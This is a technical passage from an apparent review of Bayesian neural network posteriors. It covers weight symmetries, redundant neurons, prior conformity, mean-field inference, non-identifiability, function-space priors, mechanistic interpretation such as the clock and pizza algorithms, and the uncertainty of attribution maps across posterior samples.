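The Dirichlet result describes weight settings near the minimum-norm solutions, which have the smallest sum of squared weights of all settings that compute the function. Rügamer also states that, for a fixed width, the posterior concentrates on these solutions as the number of examples grows. His derivation compares weight settings that minimise the loss with weight decay. These settings are the highest peaks of the posterior, but a peak may contain little of the probability, and with a fixed Gaussian prior it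 does not follow that the posterior concentrates on the minimum-norm solutions.

When the slope of the two-weight network is known to be exactly 1, the minimum-norm solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Yet with a prior variance of 1, one weight is at least twice the size of the other in about 44% of the posterior. More data cannot change this figure, because the slope is already known exactly.

An identity that Kobialka and colleagues prove for ReLU networks without biases makes the same point for more inputs. For each hidden neuron in a network with one output, the posterior averages satisfy

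$$E\left[\lVert a_m \rVert^2\right] - E\left[v_m^2\right] = \sigma^2 (p - 1),$$

where σ² is the prior variance. In a minimum-norm solution ‖a_m‖ equals |v_m| for every neuron, so the difference would be zero. With five inputs and a prior variance of 1 it is 4, for a hundred examples or a billion.

Redundancy makes the distance from the minimum much larger. Consider the linear network

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\, w_{2,m}\, x,$$

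which has 2M weights but computes only a slope. If the slope is known to be exactly 1, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is 2 for every M. With a prior variance of 1 and M = 100, the posterior average of that sum is about 198. Settings with large weights have lower density, but there are so many more of them that they hold nearly all the probability.

ReLU networks also have many such settings. Two neurons with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights 3 and −2 compute the same function as one neuron with those incoming weights and outgoing weight 1. Two spare neurons with equal incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel each other. Rügamer's description of the exact fits lists only splits and inactive neurons, so it leaves out these cancelling pairs. It is correct if we consider only minimum-norm solutions.

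A prior that narrows as data accumulate would force the posterior towards the minimum norm, but its variance must fall to zero more slowly than 1/n so that the data still determine the function. Lowering the temperature of the whole posterior towards zero, with the data fixed, would concentrate it on the weights with the lowest loss, including the weight-decay penalty. Without such a condition, the Dirichlet law describes only how the shares vary among weight settings already near a minimum-norm split. In either case, uncertainty about the weights persists after the function is known, and rescaled copies add to it.

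### Weight variance that persists in experiments

Rügamer tested the theory on data from a known ReLU network with five inputs and five hidden neurons. He fitted networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 hidden neurons to between 64 and 16,384 noisy examples. Each sampling chain started from a network that an optimiser had trained to a high posterior density. He kept 1,000 samples per chain in the main experiments.

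In the network with exactly five neurons, the variance of the predictions fell towards zero as the amount of data grew, and the predictions approached the true function. But the total variance of the weights across chains stayed constant. This variance came from the order of the neurons, because it vanished within a single ordering. It is surprising that it vanished under a fixed prior, since rescaling should leave some variance. Either the prior was narrow compared with the size of the weights, or the chains did not move far along the rescaled solutions.

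Wider networks add the uncertainty from splitting. With 40 neurons, uncertainty in the weights stayed almost constant from the smallest dataset to the largest, while uncertainty in the function fell below a preset threshold at the fifth step. Width also made little difference to accuracy once there were enough data. With 64 examples, the posterior's root-mean-square test error was 0.220 for five neurons and 0.299 for 40, but with 2,048 examples the errors were 0.203 and 0.204.

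Rügamer checked the distribution of the shares by matching each sampled neuron to the true neuron with the most similar incoming weight direction, then measuring each copy's share of its group's total. For groups of 2 to 14 copies, the shares agreed closely with the predicted Beta distributions. This supports α = 3 over α = 1/2, which would give very different curves. A second test, which did not force the shares to sum to 1, found that the average squared size of a copy was close to 1/k, as the theory predicts near the minimum norm. The samples therefore seem to have been near minimum-norm solutions, but the test cannot show that more data moved them there, because the optimiser had already put them close at the start.

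Persistent weight variance also makes checks on the sampler misleading. A standard convergence statistic compares the variance between chains with the variance within them. It can stay high when chains have settled on different splits, even if they all make the same predictions. Rügamer found that subtracting the variance between these equivalent splits gave a better indication of convergence.

### Misleading estimates of a weight's importance

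Some methods use posterior uncertainty to decide which weights matter. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, is meant to preserve a network's performance on one task while it trains on a second. It penalises changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's importance for the first task, usually estimated from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how fast the network's predictions change as the weights move in each direction. Its diagonal only covers changes to one weight at a time, so it does not capture how a change in one copy of a neuron can cancel a change in another.

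Rügamer tried this method on a network with 20 hidden neurons and two tasks that both needed the same five. The tasks differed only in how the output combined those five neurons. The standard estimate inflated the importance of each group of copies about sevenfold, which made the network too resistant to change. After he corrected for the copies, the error on the second task fell by about 0.125, and it improved at all five penalty strengths he tried.

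The correction depended on knowing which neurons were equivalent, which is rarely known outside synthetic examples. The comparison also measures only the second task. If the inflation is roughly uniform, removing it is equivalent to weakening the penalty sevenfold, which would help the second task anyway, possibly at the expense of the first. Still, the experiment shows that scores assigned to individual weights can overstate their importance several times over. An explanation that ranked components by such scores would have the same problem.

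### Why redundant weights look like the prior

In wide networks, the marginal of a single weight often resembles its prior, which Kobialka and colleagues call prior conformity. The linear network with M hidden neurons shows how this can happen in a posterior that has learned the function perfectly. Suppose again that the slope is exactly 1 and the prior variance is 1. Every weight has a posterior mean of zero. Its variance and its correlation with the other weight of the same neuron are:

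| Hidden neurons | Variance of each weight | Correlation within a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With 100 neurons, a plot of any one weight would be almost indistinguishable from the prior, and a plot of any two would look like a round, uncorrelated cloud. The slope is still certain, because the data have determined a relation among all 200 weights. Each neuron's two weights have a covariance of 1/M, and the M covariances add up to exactly 1, the slope.

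For general networks, Kobialka and colleagues argue from a Gaussian approximation around one good setting of the weights. In a direction that does not change the predictions on the training data, the likelihood is flat and only the prior limits the weights, so the posterior variance equals the prior variance. To first order, n training examples constrain at most n directions in a network with one output. With 10,000 weights and 1,000 examples, at least 9,000 directions keep their prior variance. A single weight usually mixes many of these directions with a few constrained ones, so its marginal posterior looks like the prior.

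A related result concerns whole layers. For ReLU networks of any depth without biases, Kobialka and colleagues prove that

$$E\left[\lVert W_l \rVert^2\right] - E\left[\lVert W_{l+1} \rVert^2\right] = \sigma^2 (d_l - d_{l+1}),$$

where ‖W_l‖² is the sum of squared weights in layer l and d_l is the number of weights in it. They call this property balancedness. Two layers with equally many weights have the same average sum of squares, whatever the data. If layers differ in size, the posterior moves each layer's sum away from its prior value by the same amount.

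Suppose a network has layers of 80, 256 and 16 weights and a prior variance of 1, so the expected sums of squared weights under the prior are also 80, 256 and 16. If the data raise the first sum to 90, they must raise the others to 266 and 26. These increases are 12.5%, 4% and 62.5%, so the largest layer stays proportionally closest to the prior. Balance between layers follows from the architecture and the prior, so it is not evidence that the network has divided a task evenly among them.

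Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million posterior samples to see what the marginals look like in practice. Their largest run used 10,000 chains to sample a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons each, fitted to airfoil noise measurements. Weights between hidden layers had marginals close to the Gaussian prior, while many weights in the first and last layers had marginals with several peaks or tight concentration. Kobialka and colleagues attribute the difference to biases, which break the rescaling symmetry at the network's input and output. The small size of the last layer may also contribute, though the balance formula does not apply exactly to networks with biases. Eight million samples from a much smaller network on the same data showed sharp, separate patterns instead.

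The smooth marginals came from pooling many chains with different starting points, so they do not show that one chain moves freely through the whole posterior. The pooled samples still reflected the data. In two networks of different sizes, the weights were correlated in an intricate pattern, and because the prior treats all weights as independent, correlations in the exact posterior can come only from the data. Kobialka and colleagues also found groups of neurons whose outgoing weights could change in ways that offset each other, with almost no effect on the output. Such groups became more common as networks grew. Prediction quality levelled off after 10 to 20 chains, far too few to map the distribution of the weights.

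### When an approximation ignores the data

Marginals that resemble the prior can also mean that an approximation has failed to learn. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) studied mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior with an independent distribution for each weight. They proved that for odd activation functions such as tanh, with Gaussian noise of constant variance, the best such approximation's predictions converge to the prior's as the network's width goes to infinity. The proof does not cover ReLU, which is not odd.

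The linear network shows why independence can have this effect. When its output is divided by √M and each weight has prior variance 1, predictions under the prior have the same typical size at every width. If the weights are independent, the average slope can differ from zero only if weights have nonzero averages. Variational inference penalizes departures from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The penalty for an average slope of 1 is at least √M, or 100 for a network with 10,000 neurons. The improvement in fit on a fixed dataset is limited, so beyond some width the penalty exceeds it and the best approximation stays near the prior.

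Correlated weights avoid this penalty. If the two weights of each neuron have zero means and a correlation of 1/√M, the average slope is again 1, but the total KL divergence from the prior is only about ½ at large M. The mean-field assumption rules out these weak correlations, which a plot of single weights cannot show but which let a wide network fit the data while staying close to the prior.

Coker and colleagues measured the effect on a dataset of two points by tracking how far the average prediction moved from the prior average of zero as the width changed. They also trained networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096,000 neurons. Mean-field inference does learn in ordinary networks, which are much narrower, though often less well than sampling. In Kobialka and colleagues' benchmark on the airfoil data, which used three hidden layers of 16 neurons, mean-field inference had a root-mean-square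 error of 0.276, compared with 0.184 for sampling.

When the marginal distributions of the weights look like the prior, the predictions show why. If they match the prior's predictions, the approximation does not reflect the data. If they fit the data, the information is in relations among the weights.

### When ambiguity changes the predictions

Split neurons are harmless for prediction because every split gives the same output for every input. Ambiguity is more dangerous when two settings agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes such a case in networks with latent inputs. Each example has an observed input x and an unobserved random input z, assumed independent of x. For instance, x might be a patient's body mass index and z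 the patient's stress on that day.

Their simplest network has one neuron that depends on W(x + z). For any nonzero C, replace the weight and the latent inputs by

$$\hat{W} = \frac{W}{C}, \qquad \hat{z} = (C - 1)x + Cz.$$

Then Ŵ(x + ẑ) = W(x + z), so the training data fit exactly as well as before. If W = 2 and C = 2/3, then Ŵ = 3. A training example with x = 1 and z = 0.5 has ẑ = 0, and both versions give the neuron an input of 3. But ẑ depends on x, whereas the model draws z for a new example independently of x, so z no longer offsets the change in the weight. At x = 1 and z = 0, the neuron's input is 2 in the original version and 3 in the altered one.

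The prior on the latent inputs can make the altered version more probable. If z has variance 1 and the average of x² is 2, the average of ẑ² is only 2/3. These smaller values have a higher prior density, which raises the altered version's log posterior density by about 1/6 per example. With 1,000 examples the advantage is about 167, whereas the prior on W is counted only once. In an ordinary network the prior has less influence as data accumulate, but here every new example adds another latent input with its own prior. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the peak of the joint posterior over weights and latent inputs moves away from the true values as the data grow.

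On three artificial datasets, some combinations of weights and latent inputs had much higher joint density than the true ones. On one dataset, the log density was −1,560 at such a false peak and −2,516 at the true values. The functions at these peaks fitted poorly because the latent inputs had memorised the training inputs. Mean-field variational inference was also affected. Starting it from the false peak gave a better value of the variational objective than starting from the true values in all five draws of each dataset.

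These results concern the peak of the joint posterior and approximations that stay near it. Yacoby and colleagues leave open whether the exact posterior, averaged over all latent inputs, would still recover the right predictions. To fix the ambiguity, they restrict the approximation to solutions in which the inferred latent inputs are independent of x, as the model assumes. This improved predictions on artificial and real data.

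## What is lost when weights are replaced by functions

Swapping, splitting or rescaling neurons changes a network's weights but not its predictions. Many researchers conclude that the posterior is a distribution over functions, and that the weights are only a means of computing with it. This view removes most of the problems with interpreting the weights' marginal distributions, but it also discards the part of the posterior that could describe how a network works.

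### The argument for functions

The argument has four steps:

1. The weights affect a prediction only through the function they compute.
2. All weight settings that compute the same function therefore have the same likelihood, so one can apply Bayes' rule to functions directly.
3. Symmetries and redundant neurons change the weights without changing the function, so they create no ambiguity in a posterior over functions.
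4. Whatever a posterior ought to explain is a property of the function.

If all four hold, one should interpret the functions and ignore the weights.

The second step has a simple mathematical form. Let F be a set of functions, for example all those that put a certain photograph in the class "cat". Its prior probability P(F) is the probability that weights drawn from the prior compute one of them. After the data,

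$$P(F \mid D) = \frac{1}{p(D)} \int_F p(D \mid f)\, dP(f).$$

No weights appear in this formula. The prior over weights matters only because it determines P.

Wilson and Izmailov make the strongest case for this view. They write that the prior over parameters, "in isolation, has no meaning", because its effect depends on the architecture. With a standard Gaussian prior on every weight, the slope of the linear model y = wx has about an 8% chance of being within 0.1 of zero. In the two-weight network, where the slope is w₁w₂, the chance is about 22%. Wilson and Izmailov also drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits. The untrained network's outputs were more strongly correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. The Gaussian contains no information about digits, so the higher correlation comes from the way the architecture turns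 weights into functions.

Other researchers start by choosing a prior over functions. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Shengyang Sun and colleagues, 2019) fits a network's distribution over functions while penalising its distance from a chosen prior, such as a Gaussian process. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ba-Hien Tran and colleagues, 2022) keeps a prior on the weights but tunes it until the resulting functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. A prior over functions is easier to justify than one over weights, because an analyst may well know how smooth a function should be.

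D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, warn that an ensemble can look diverse because its members have different weights, even though they compute the same function. They add a repulsive force to training that pushes the members apart. If the force depends on distance between weights, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of the two-weight network count as well separated, even though both give the line y = x. If it depends on distance between outputs, their distance is zero, and the members must give different lines to count as separated. Because functions can't be compared at infinitely many inputs, D'Angelo and Fortuin compare them on a batch of training inputs. In practice, two networks are often treated as the same function if their outputs match on some chosen inputs.

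### Approximations that respect equivalent weights

The weights are harder to ignore when the posterior is approximated in weight space. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) study the Laplace approximation in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. Samples from its Gaussian often fit even the training data badly.

The two-weight network shows why. Suppose the data fix the slope at exactly 1, the trained weights are (1, 1), and the prior variance is 1. To first order, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged. The Gauss–Newton matrix, a common approximation to the curvature of the loss, is therefore zero in this direction, and only the prior limits the Gaussian there. Its samples have the form

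$$\left(1 + \tfrac{u}{\sqrt{2}},\; 1 - \tfrac{u}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

and their slope is 1 − u²/2. The average slope is ½, and about 16% of samples have a negative slope, although the data leave no doubt that it is 1. The settings that really preserve the slope lie on a curve, and the Gaussian follows a straight line that leaves it.

A popular remedy is to predict with the network's first-order approximation around the trained weights. In the example, every sample then has a slope of exactly 1. Roy and colleagues explain this linearisation's success in the same way. They also propose a random walk that predicts with the original network. It moves only in directions that change the predictions on the training data, and recalculates those directions at every step. In the example, it would stay at (1, 1) because the data fix the slope. With the same prior variance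 for all three methods, the walk was 98.7% accurate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, compared with 92.6% for the linearised method and 14.6% for ordinary samples from the Gaussian. This is strong evidence that the treatment of equivalent weights matters for prediction.

With a Gaussian prior, the exact posterior gives very different densities to the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though they compute the same line. This contradicts the general claim by Roy and colleagues that the true posterior should give a function one density, however the weights represent it. The exact posterior does assign an unambiguous total probability to a set of functions, obtained by integrating over all the weights that compute those functions. Roy and colleagues mention this integral but consider it impractical.

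Their definition of equivalence is also looser than equality of functions, because two settings are equivalent if a smooth path connects them along which the predictions on the training set never change. Under this definition, a neuron that is off for every training input can change freely, even though it may fire on a new input. Roy and colleagues prove that a different random walk that stays among equivalent settings has no predictive variance on the training data but can have some elsewhere. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* describes a related case, in which weight settings with low training error correspond to separate peaks of the predictive distribution. In these cases the functions themselves differ, and an interpretation should keep those differences.

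### Three levels of description

The fourth step of the argument fails if we want to know how a network computes its outputs. We can describe a trained network by its exact weights, by its weights up to symmetry, or by its function. Two settings of the weights are the same up to symmetry if permutations, sign flips or rescalings turn one into the other. The exact weights determine the weights up to symmetry, which in turn determine the function, but the reverse does not generally hold.

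| Claim | Least detailed description that can settle it |
|---|---|
| The fifth neuron responds to cats | Exact weights |
| Exactly one neuron responds to cats | Weights up to symmetry |
| The network labels this photograph "cat" | Function |

Claims about mechanism belong to the middle level, between the exact weights and the function. The exact weights include the numbering of the neurons, which does not affect the steps of a computation. The function is not enough to identify those steps if different steps can lead to the same outputs. Even the middle level includes some irrelevant detail. When two neurons share the work of one, 36:64 and 50:50 splits count as different, but few people would call them different mechanisms.

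By Sussmann's theorem, the middle level and the function contain the same information in a minimal network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. The difference between them matters in networks with redundant neurons or several layers, which include nearly all networks that people want to explain.

The middle level also depends on which symmetries the architecture has. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* points out that a linear hidden layer allows rotations as well as permutations. Let w₁ and w₂ be the lists of outgoing and incoming weights of two hidden neurons, so that the slope is their inner product. With w₁ = w₂ = (1, 0), only the first neuron contributes to the slope. Rotating both lists by 45° gives w₁ = w₂ = (0.71, 0.71), and each neuron now contributes half of the slope. A Gaussian prior gives the two settings the same density.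 In this network, "only one neuron contributes" is therefore not a claim about mechanism, because a symmetry can make it false. In a ReLU or tanh network, a general rotation changes the function, so such a claim can be meaningful.

### Modular addition

Modular addition is a well-studied example of one task with several mechanisms. The task is to add two whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by p. On a clock face p is 12, and 9 + 5 gives 2. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that networks trained on this task learn different algorithms, and that small changes to the training settings can determine which one appears.

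Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. Choose a whole number k that is not a multiple of the prime p, and give each number a the angle θₐ = 2πka/p. The "clock" algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points to find the angle of their sum, using identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b.$$

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is largest when c is the correct remainder.

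The "pizza" algorithm does not multiply the inputs. It takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies on the line through the centre at half the angle of the sum. Absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute, then remove the ambiguity about which side of the centre it is on. A simple version uses the score

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\right| \left(|\cos\delta| - |\sin\delta|\right), \qquad \delta = \tfrac{\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c}{2}.$$

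The second factor is largest at the correct answer. The first factor depends on the distance between the inputs, because the midpoint of two nearly opposite points is close to the centre. For p = 59 and k = 1, the first factor is 1 when a = b but only about 0.027 when the inputs differ by 29. Networks can compensate by using several values of k.

If the function is just the table of correct answers, both algorithms are the same point in function space, since they agree on all 59² = 3,481 input pairs. If the function also includes the probabilities of the answers, the algorithms are different points, because the pizza algorithm is less confident about some pairs. A sufficiently detailed description of the function can therefore provide evidence about the mechanism.

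That clue can disappear entirely, because a wide enough network could store the clock's scores in a lookup table with one neuron for each input pair. The neuron for (i, j) would fire only when a = i and b = j, and its outgoing weights would be the clock's 59 scores for that pair. This network gives exactly the same probabilities as the clock for every input, but it performs no trigonometry. No permutation or rescaling turns one network into the other, so they are separate points at the middle level, even though they are the same function.

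What a weight posterior can add here follows from the rules of probability. Let A be the claim that a network uses a certain mechanism. The data depend on the weights only through the function, so

$$P(A \mid D) = \int P(A \mid f)\, dP(f \mid D).$$

The data affect only which functions are probable. P(A | f), the share of a function's weight settings that use the mechanism, depends on the architecture and the prior. In an architecture that can hold both the clock and the lookup table, all 3,481 examples would not change their relative probability from its prior value. The posterior over weights, unlike the posterior over functions, contains probabilities for mechanisms, but the relative probabilities of mechanisms that share a function come from the prior. An analyst has to examine a particular trained network to learn which of these mechanisms it uses.

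Even complete knowledge of the weights may leave several explanations of how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied small networks trained on logical functions and found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network under causal tests.

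A network for exclusive or, which returns 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, shows how this can happen. Let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad f = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

One explanation is that h₁ counts the ones, h₂ detects the case with two, and the output corrects the count from 2 to 0. Another is that the network computes "a or b", which equals h₁ − h₂, and subtracts "a and b", which equals h₂. Both describe every activation correctly. The second explanation fails a test that requires each intermediate step to have its own neuron, because no single neuron computes "a or b", but both pass a test that allows combinations of neurons. A probability for an explanation is therefore incomplete without a definition of a correct explanation.

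### Predictions in the infinite-width limit

Very wide networks are the best case for interpreting functions, because their posterior over functions has a known form. Consider

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, g(a_i \cdot x),$$

with independent Gaussian priors on all weights. For any fixed set of inputs, the outputs are sums of many independent terms, so they approach a joint Gaussian distribution as N grows. This is the Gaussian process that Neal found. With a prior variance of 1 for the outgoing weights, its kernel, the covariance between the outputs for two inputs, is

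$$K(x, x') = E\left[g(a \cdot x)\, g(a \cdot x')\right],$$

where the average is over the prior on one neuron's incoming weights. The kernel measures how similarly random neurons respond to the two inputs. It depends on the architecture and the prior, and the training labels do not change it.

If the labels have Gaussian noise of variance s², the average prediction for a new input x* is

$$E[f(x^*) \mid D] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, K(x^*, x_i), \qquad c = (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

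where K in the second formula is the table of similarities between training examples. Every prediction is thus a weighted sum of similarities to the training data. Take two noise-free examples with labels 1 and −1, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. A new input with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 has an average prediction of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its variance is 1 − 0.8² − 0.3² = 0.27.

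This explains the prediction completely without referring to any weight. It doesn't describe learned features, because in this limit there are essentially none. Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, describe training as moving the weights and hidden features infinitesimally, but still enough to fit the data. The many tiny changes add up in the output.

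The absence of feature learning depends on the factor 1/√N as well as on the width. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, note that with smaller output weights, scaled by an overall factor of 1/N, an infinitely wide network can have a kernel that depends on the data. The scaling therefore helps determine whether the hidden layer has any learned features to explain.

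### When the predictions hide the learned features

Corti and colleagues study networks whose width N grows in proportion to the number of training examples n. In this regime the predictive distribution is still that of a Gaussian process, with the original kernel rescaled by a single number fitted to the data. Someone looking only at the functions would conclude that hardly anything had changed from the infinite-width limit.

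Learning does change the hidden layer, though. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, and negligible noise, it adds a term proportional to yᵢyⱼ/N to the average similarity between the hidden responses to examples i and j. Responses to examples of the same class become slightly more alike, and responses to examples of different classes slightly less. Each change is tiny, but a measure that sums over all N neurons and averages over the examples in each class can detect them together. Corti and colleagues use the squared distance between the two classes' average hidden responses, which they calculated for 1,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. As the temperature rose from zero, the distance increased and then fell, and the peak almost disappeared when they randomised the labels.

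They also calculated the average product of two incoming weights of the same neuron. For weights from different inputs, this is zero under the prior and in the infinite-width limit, but in the proportional regime it has a finite value that depends on the data. Because the average is the same for every neuron in the layer, permutations and sign flips cannot affect it, yet it still reflects learning, which is rare for a weight statistic. It describes which inputs the neurons tend to combine, but not what any one neuron does. The results are for networks with a single hidden layer, and the calculations are exact only for very large networks.

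van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, show how much even the similarities between hidden responses can leave out. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and the network must separate two classes. In one version each class activates a single neuron at strength 10. In another each class activates 50 neurons at strength √2. The average product of the responses to two inputs is the same in both versions: 1 for inputs of the same class and 0 otherwise. But disabling one active neuron would erase a class in the first version and remove only 2% of its signal in the second.

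To see which arrangement the posterior favours, van Meegen and Sompolinsky used the 1/N scaling, which forces the hidden layer to learn strong features. In one experiment, they sampled networks with 500 hidden neurons trained on 500 examples, with orthogonal inputs and three randomly assigned classes. With ReLU neurons, three of the 500 became highly active, one for each class, and the rest carried little information about the task. With sigmoidal neurons, large groups formed, each responding to a particular combination of classes. In linear networks, every neuron responded to all classes to varying degrees.

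The linear case shows the risk of relying on predictions most clearly. Its hidden layer learned strong features of the task, yet its average prediction was identical to that of the infinite-width Gaussian process, which learns no features. Only the variance of its predictions was lower. Lower variance also accounted for most of the improvement in test error with the other two kinds of neuron.

These results also show the difference between knowing the exact weights and knowing them up to symmetry. In the ReLU networks, the same three neurons stayed active throughout each sampling run, but by permutation symmetry any other three could have taken their place. The number of active neurons is therefore part of the mechanism, while their positions are arbitrary. In networks with two hidden layers and S-shaped activation functions, neurons in the first layer exchanged roles during sampling, but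 the first and last samples had the same structure after van Meegen and Sompolinsky reordered the neurons.

The arrangement depends strongly on the prior, as the formula for P(A | D) suggests. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky made the prior variance of the output weights shrink as the dataset grew. They acknowledge that this is uncommon in practice, but consider it crucial to the result. The numerical labels also mattered. In the S-shaped networks, raising the target for "not this class" from 0.1 to 0.5, while keeping the target for "this class" at 1, reduced the number of response patterns from six to four. The classes stayed the same, so the mechanism depended partly on how the researchers had encoded them.

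Barbier and colleagues ask how much data it takes for the posterior to reveal particular neurons. They generate the labels with a "teacher" network whose weights they know, and give the examples to a Bayesian "student" with the same architecture and the correct prior. The width is proportional to the input dimension d, and the number of examples is proportional to d², roughly the number of weights.

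Below a critical amount of data, a student with one hidden layer learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. The student predicts better than a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, but its neurons do not correspond to the teacher's. Above that amount, individual student neurons begin to align with individual teacher neurons. If the teacher's output weights differ in size, the student's neurons align first with the teacher neurons that have the largest output weights. In deeper networks, the layers nearest the input need less data to align than later layers.

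This alignment is possible because the teacher and student have equal width and their activation function lacks rotational symmetry. When every neuron squares its input and the output weights are equal, the function is proportional to xᵀWᵀWx, where W is the matrix of incoming weights. Replacing W with QW, for any rotation Q, leaves the function unchanged, so data cannot identify the individual neurons. Even without this symmetry, several neurons in a student wider than its teacher could share one teacher neuron's role in different proportions.

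A sampler may also fail to find what the posterior contains. In an experiment with 150 inputs and 75 hidden neurons, Barbier and colleagues obtained the best achievable error by starting Hamiltonian Monte Carlo close to the teacher's weights, which is impossible when the teacher is unknown. They argue that for many teachers, the time needed to align with the teacher from an uninformed start grows exponentially with d. Their practical algorithms often stayed at unaligned solutions, especially when the teacher's output weights took only discrete values. Samples can therefore consistently show no neuron with a specific role, even when the exact posterior identifies the teacher's neurons.

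## Using posterior samples to measure the uncertainty of explanations

A posterior over weights can be useful even if nobody interprets the weights. One can sample networks from it, explain each network with an ordinary method, and see how much the explanations differ. If the explanation of a prediction changes across samples, an explanation from a single trained network deserves less trust.

### A distribution over attribution maps

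An attribution map scores each input feature, such as a pixel, for its contribution to a prediction. Let R_w(x) be the map that some method produces for the network with weights w and the input x. Because w is uncertain, the map is uncertain too. The probability that it belongs to a set A of maps is

$$P(R \in A \mid x, D) = \int_{\{w \,:\, R_w(x) \in A\}} p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) proposed this approach. The revised journal version (2025) reports that 100 sampled networks are enough for stable results.

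A spread of maps can mean that the data don't determine how much each feature contributes, even when they determine the prediction fairly precisely. This happens in the earlier linear model with two inputs correlated at 0.99. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, the prior is weak and there are 100 examples. For the input (1, 1), the posterior standard deviation is about 0.71 for each feature's contribution to the output but only 0.10 for the prediction.

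### Average, intersection and union

Bykov and colleagues summarise the sampled maps in three ways, pixel by pixel. The average is the mean score, the "intersection" is the 5th percentile and the "union" is the 95th. Imagine 100 sampled cat classifiers that score four parts of a photograph:

| Part | First 50 networks | Other 50 networks | Intersection | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
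| Nose | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Left ear | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Right ear | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Collar | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average explanation has the clearest meaning. For gradient maps, it is also the explanation of the average output, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Bykov and colleagues prove the same for two other attribution methods.

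The percentile maps lack this property. In the example, each network uses exactly one ear, but the union shows both and the intersection shows neither. Percentiles computed separately for each pixel don't show which pixels a network uses together, just as the marginals of single weights don't show which weight values occur together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the meaning of such marginals as an open question in the field.

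Clustering whole maps preserves the combinations of features within each map. Bykov and colleagues sorted one small network's maps for a picture of trousers into seven clusters. In 2021 they concluded that Bayesian networks "implicitly employ multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies". They kept that phrase in the 2025 version but also wrote that the clusters need not correspond to separate peaks of the posterior.

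Their main test used handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so that only the digit could help with classification. They approximated the posterior in three ways and drew 100 maps for each of 10,000 images. With an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, the intersection placed nearly all its positive relevance on the digit, compared with 94% for the average and 77% for the union. The AUC, which is the chance that a random digit pixel scores higher than a random background pixel, was 0.16 for the intersection, 0.50 for the average and 0.88 for the union.

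Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union covers more of the digit and the intersection is more precise. But poor coverage alone would not produce an AUC of 0.16, which is far below chance. More likely, scores on the digit vary widely around zero, like those of the collar, while background scores stay close to zero. The 5th percentile would then be lowest on the digit and the 95th highest, so the AUC would mostly reflect where the maps vary.

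The results also depended on how the posterior was approximated. With a Laplace approximation, the intersection placed only 78% of its positive relevance on the digit, compared with 85% for an ordinary map from the mean weights. The standard deviation across images was 0.41, the same as if 78% of the images had scored 1 and the rest 0.

On microscope images of lung tissue, the union was somewhat better than an ordinary map at locating the cancer cells that pathologists had marked (AUC 0.72 against 0.65), and the intersection was worse (0.61). The standard deviation across images was about 0.17, so the improvement was modest.

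The intersection seems most useful for detecting shortcuts. Bykov and colleagues examined classifiers that recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The watermark remained visible in the intersection map, which means that at least 95% of the sampled networks gave it positive relevance. Counting samples in this way estimates the probability of an explanation. How far the estimate generalises depends on where the samples came from. Bykov and colleagues obtained samples for a pretrained ImageNet classifier by applying dropout to one trained network. Agreement among such samples does not show that a network trained again on the same photographs would use the watermark.

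### Equivalent weights and input attributions

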